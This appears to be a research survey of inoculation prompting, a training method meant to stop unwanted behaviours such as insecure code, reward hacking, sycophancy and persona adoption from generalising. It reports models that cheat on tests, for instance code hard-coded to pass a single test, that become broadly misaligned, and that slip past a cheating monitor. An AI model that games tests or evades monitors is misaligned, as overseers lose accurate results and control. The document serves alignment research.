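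Reinforcement learning has a further limit, because it can reward only what the model already does. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) suggests that earlier safety training may therefore act as a buffer, since a model that almost never produces harmful answers leaves almost none to reinforce. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that models without safety training became much more misaligned under reinforcement learning than models with it. They did not find this difference when the models were trained on supplied answers.

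Once a model stumbles on a rewarded habit, the habit can spread widely. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems, with a marking system it could trick. By the end of training, the model cheated in about half of its answers, whether it was given the training prompt or one that told it not to cheat.

A developer can ask a model to play the treasurer, save its answers, and then train the same model on them with the request removed. The model wrote every word, as an improviser does, but it would seldom have written these answers without the request. The loss is therefore high, and the training may change the model as much as training on someone else's text would. To separate the effect of authorship from that of improbability, researchers could train two copies of one model on different sets of treasurer's answers, one written by the model in that persona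 and the other by a different model. Both sets would need to be equally improbable under the original model. The researchers could then compare how much each copy's advice about savings changes.

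## Inoculation prompting: training with a stated reason

A developer who has asked a model to write the treasurer's answers can keep or delete that request before training on them. The first sign that this choice matters came from a control experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The answers were the same as in the main experiment, where nobody had asked for insecure code, but fine-tuning on them did not seem to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

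According to Dubiński and colleagues, Betley and colleagues thought this was because an assistant can write insecure code for a class without having bad intentions. The result resembles the payment experiment, in which men paid twenty dollars to lie changed their opinion much less than men paid one dollar. Both experiments add an outside reason for the same act. Festinger would have called the class an external justification. Bem might have said that an observer who knew about the class would learn little about the programmer from the code.

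However, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the requested code later wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the unrequested code. The request mainly stopped the effects of the training from spreading to other subjects.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Daniel Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method, as did a second group led by Nevan Wichers. Tan suggested the name "inoculation prompting" when the groups discovered they were testing the same idea.

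The developer starts with questions and answers that teach something useful along with something unwanted. They add to each question an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, but they leave the answers unchanged and fine-tune the model on the result. People then use the model without the instruction. For the treasurer's answers, the instruction might be "You are a university treasurer who wants higher fees."

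In one of their simplest experiments, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They then asked it other questions, with a neutral prompt to be concise. The table shows how many of its answers had only one of these two features.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
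| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model learned both to answer in Spanish and to write in capitals when it was trained with a neutral instruction. When it was instead trained with an instruction to respond in Spanish, it mostly answered in English afterwards, although every training answer was in Spanish. But when it was given a slightly different neutral prompt, only 35 per cent of its answers were in English capitals. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also reduced the use of capitals, so inoculation can suppress a habit the developer wants to keep.

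Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three kinds of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the misalignment in all three cases. When tested without the instruction, these models still wrote insecure code, cheated on similar tasks and stated odd tastes.

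The instruction has to describe the behaviour. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented misalignment, but a very similar one that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not. A payment of twenty dollars, by contrast, can explain a lie about almost anything.

### Cheating on programming tests

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) focuses on whether models can still learn the useful part of flawed examples. In one training example, the user asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor and includes a test that expects 2 for the input 10. The supplied answer is a function that always returns 2, which passes the test but is wrong for 15. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task.

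The researchers added instructions asking for code that would pass only the given test. A Qwen model trained with such an instruction, entirely on reward hacks, cheated less and solved more problems than a copy trained without one. With two of the four instructions, it also solved more problems than it had before training, probably because the examples had taught it to follow requests and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse.

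Inoculation also helped in three other tests, in which small models learned to judge restaurant reviews by an irrelevant detail, agree with users' wrong answers in maths, or write abusive replies on Reddit. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the maths test, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" worked poorly.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning in 2025. Models that learned to reward hack during this training had also become misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent on later tests that left out the instruction. Ordinary safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70 per cent of it on some tests where the model carried out tasks.

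When MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts in finished transcripts to permit hacking and then fine-tuned a model on them, the model was still misaligned. In the successful version, the model had written its answers with the instruction already in the prompt, so they were answers it was reasonably likely to give under that instruction. When the instruction is added afterwards, the answers may not be ones the model would be likely to give under it.

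Later results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite a study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

### How much one example teaches

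The earlier arithmetic about personas shows why an instruction might help. There, one example raised a persona's weight from 0.05 to 0.72 because the default persona had only a 0.01 probability of giving the answer. Suppose an instruction asking for the answer raises that probability to 0.4 and leaves the other persona's at 0.5. The persona's weight after one example is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.4}=\frac{0.025}{0.405}\approx0.06$$

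The answer is now almost as likely from the default persona, so it is only weak evidence of which persona wrote it. But this evidence accumulates, and the persona's weight would be 0.33 after ten such examples and 0.82 after twenty. The weight grows more slowly the closer the instruction brings the two probabilities.

This suggests that the instructions that elicit a behaviour most strongly should also inoculate best, and that weaker ones should become less effective as training continues. Wichers and colleagues found some support for both predictions. In four tests, how strongly an instruction elicited a behaviour correlated with how well it inoculated (0.57 to 0.90). In a fifth, none of the instructions elicited any cheating, so the researchers could not use elicitation strength to pick the best one. The evidence that inoculation weakens with longer training comes only from preliminary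 experiments.

The argument also works without personas. If an instruction raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.4, the token's contribution to the loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.9. As Anthropic explains in a summary of Wichers and colleagues' study, a model that already cheats when told to does not need to learn to cheat from training.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this mathematically. Let *q* be the probability of an answer under the behaviour that training favours, and π₀ its probability under the original model. *C*₀ is a neutral prompt, *C*ₛ is the same prompt with the instruction, and β is a constant. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the answer,

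$$\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}=\beta\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}$$

The left side is what training still has to teach when the instruction is present. The first term on the right is what training would have to teach without the instruction, and the second term is the part the instruction already accounts for. If the instruction makes an answer forty times more likely, that part is β log 40, or about 3.7β.

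### Putting the instruction back

An inoculated model might have learned less, or it might have learned just as much but show it only when the instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the insecure code that users had requested for a class. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as part of preparing class materials. Copies trained on secure code were almost never misaligned either way. Copies of GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues had used, gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time with the class prompt.

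The effect was much stronger with another set of examples, which contained 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual format. When a question asked for this format, GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Most copies trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent.

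The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought Hitler back in many answers. However, an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century suppressed the persona in every copy, and only very similar instructions brought it back.

Some prompts that restore the misalignment look harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when prompted to be truth-seeking. The original model and models trained on secure code did not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that restore more of the behaviour produce activations closer to those under the training instruction. This may be why an opposite instruction can also restore the behaviour, since it shares most of its words with the original, but the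 evidence is only a correlation.

In Dubiński and colleagues' trivia experiment, on-policy training made the behaviour harder to restore in GPT-4.1. Copies trained on the model's own wrong answers were misaligned only under the exact instruction, not under harmless or opposite versions of it. Written reasoning also reduced misalignment in a DeepSeek model trained on another model's wrong answers. With the instruction restored, the model gave misaligned answers 18.4 per cent of the time if the training examples had no reasoning, and 3.1 per cent if they included reasoning, such as a note that the user wanted an incorrect answer. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from those examples, the rate was 6.3 per cent, still below 18.4 per cent, so the stated reasons account for only part of the improvement.

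### Surprise, conditioning and character

These results are difficult to explain if inoculation works only by making the training answers less surprising, because the model should then change little in any context. The Hitler models changed a great deal, and the change depended on the prompt.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that models tie what they learn to the instruction. In six combinations of models and habits, ordinary inoculation also weakened the habit the researchers wanted to keep, although the instruction had not asked for that habit. If every training example includes the instruction, none shows the model that the good habit should continue without it.

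They improved the results by picking out a small set of examples that showed only the good habit and pairing them with varied, ordinary prompts. The set made up 5 per cent of the data, but they repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training. The models kept more of the good habit and showed less of the bad one. Repeating the same examples with the inoculation instruction helped less, so changing the prompts mattered too.

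Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke (2026) tested this explanation in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which repeats seven experiments from the two original papers. They attribute part of the benefit to the model linking its behaviour to whatever fixed prompt it sees in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant instructions worked much worse in both original papers.

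The best evidence that surprise matters comes from an experiment by Tan and colleagues. They first trained a Qwen model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". When they then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they used an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt instead, it spoke German as Bob too. "You are Alice" does not mention German, and the instruction did not work in a model that had skipped the first stage. It therefore seems to work because the first stage had already made the model likely to answer in German as Alice. But a similar experiment with capital letters produced a weaker effect.

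*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a follow-up by one of the method's developers, describes a case that also fits. The instruction that finally worked was a variant of the one used to generate the training data, and such an instruction should make the data unusually predictable. In one exception, however, Wichers and colleagues found that showing a model an example of cheating inoculated it well even though the example elicited no cheating.

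The persona account is most useful for explaining why Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code but did not become malicious. If the instruction had reduced learning overall, or made everything the models learned depend on its presence, insecure code should have become less common too. On the persona account, the models can keep the coding habit because, with the instruction, the habit no longer implies anything about the assistant's character. An article on Anthropic's *persona selection model* compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. A supporter of the surprise account could reply that the words "malicious, evil" make malice unsurprising but don't make particular programming errors easier to predict.

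Character does less to explain why inoculation separates Spanish from capital letters, and sometimes the effect seems to depend on a single word. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers from a copy they had told to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal about 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent. Telling the model during training that it hated owls prevented the increase, but telling it that it loved birds did not.

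These explanations are compatible, and the persona arithmetic already combines surprise with character. None of them involves discomfort or requires the model to want an excuse. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" isn't an excuse, since it offers no good reason for writing insecure code. Some instructions do include a reason. For one in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the reason is that cheating will help the developers find weaknesses in their tests. But an instruction can work without one, so its effect seems to depend on making the behaviour predictable, and a justification may be just one way to do that.

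This makes Bem's theory a closer comparison than Festinger's, although Bem's observers judged what a person believed, whereas training only makes some text more likely. The return of the behaviour has no clear counterpart in the payment experiment. A man paid twenty dollars to lie might well tell the same lie again for another twenty, but the inoculated models do worse things than their examples taught them, sometimes in response to an instruction that means the opposite.

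### Side effects and use in practice

Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. One of the two, a Qwen model, also became more likely to follow harmful instructions unrelated to its training. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

Inoculation prompting can suppress a bad answer without producing a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim about a maths problem. A useful response has to reject the claim and supply the right answer, and a model may not learn to do that from examples of agreement.

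A user can also type the training instruction. Africa and Holmes tried this on models trained with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' improved method, and where the comparison was informative, 12 to 32 per cent of answers were misaligned. They then replaced the English instruction with a new token and removed the token before anyone used the model, so no user could type it. The rate fell to at most 8 per cent. The token method worked for some kinds of cheating but failed for sycophancy and harassment, and an attacker with access to the weights could still recover some harmful behaviour from two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

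Developers already use inoculation when training large commercial models. Anthropic reported using it in its "highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6, and in April 2026 described it as a backup measure in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The second report also says that, during a test, Anthropic's monitor for cheating in training failed to flag one reward hack because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible.
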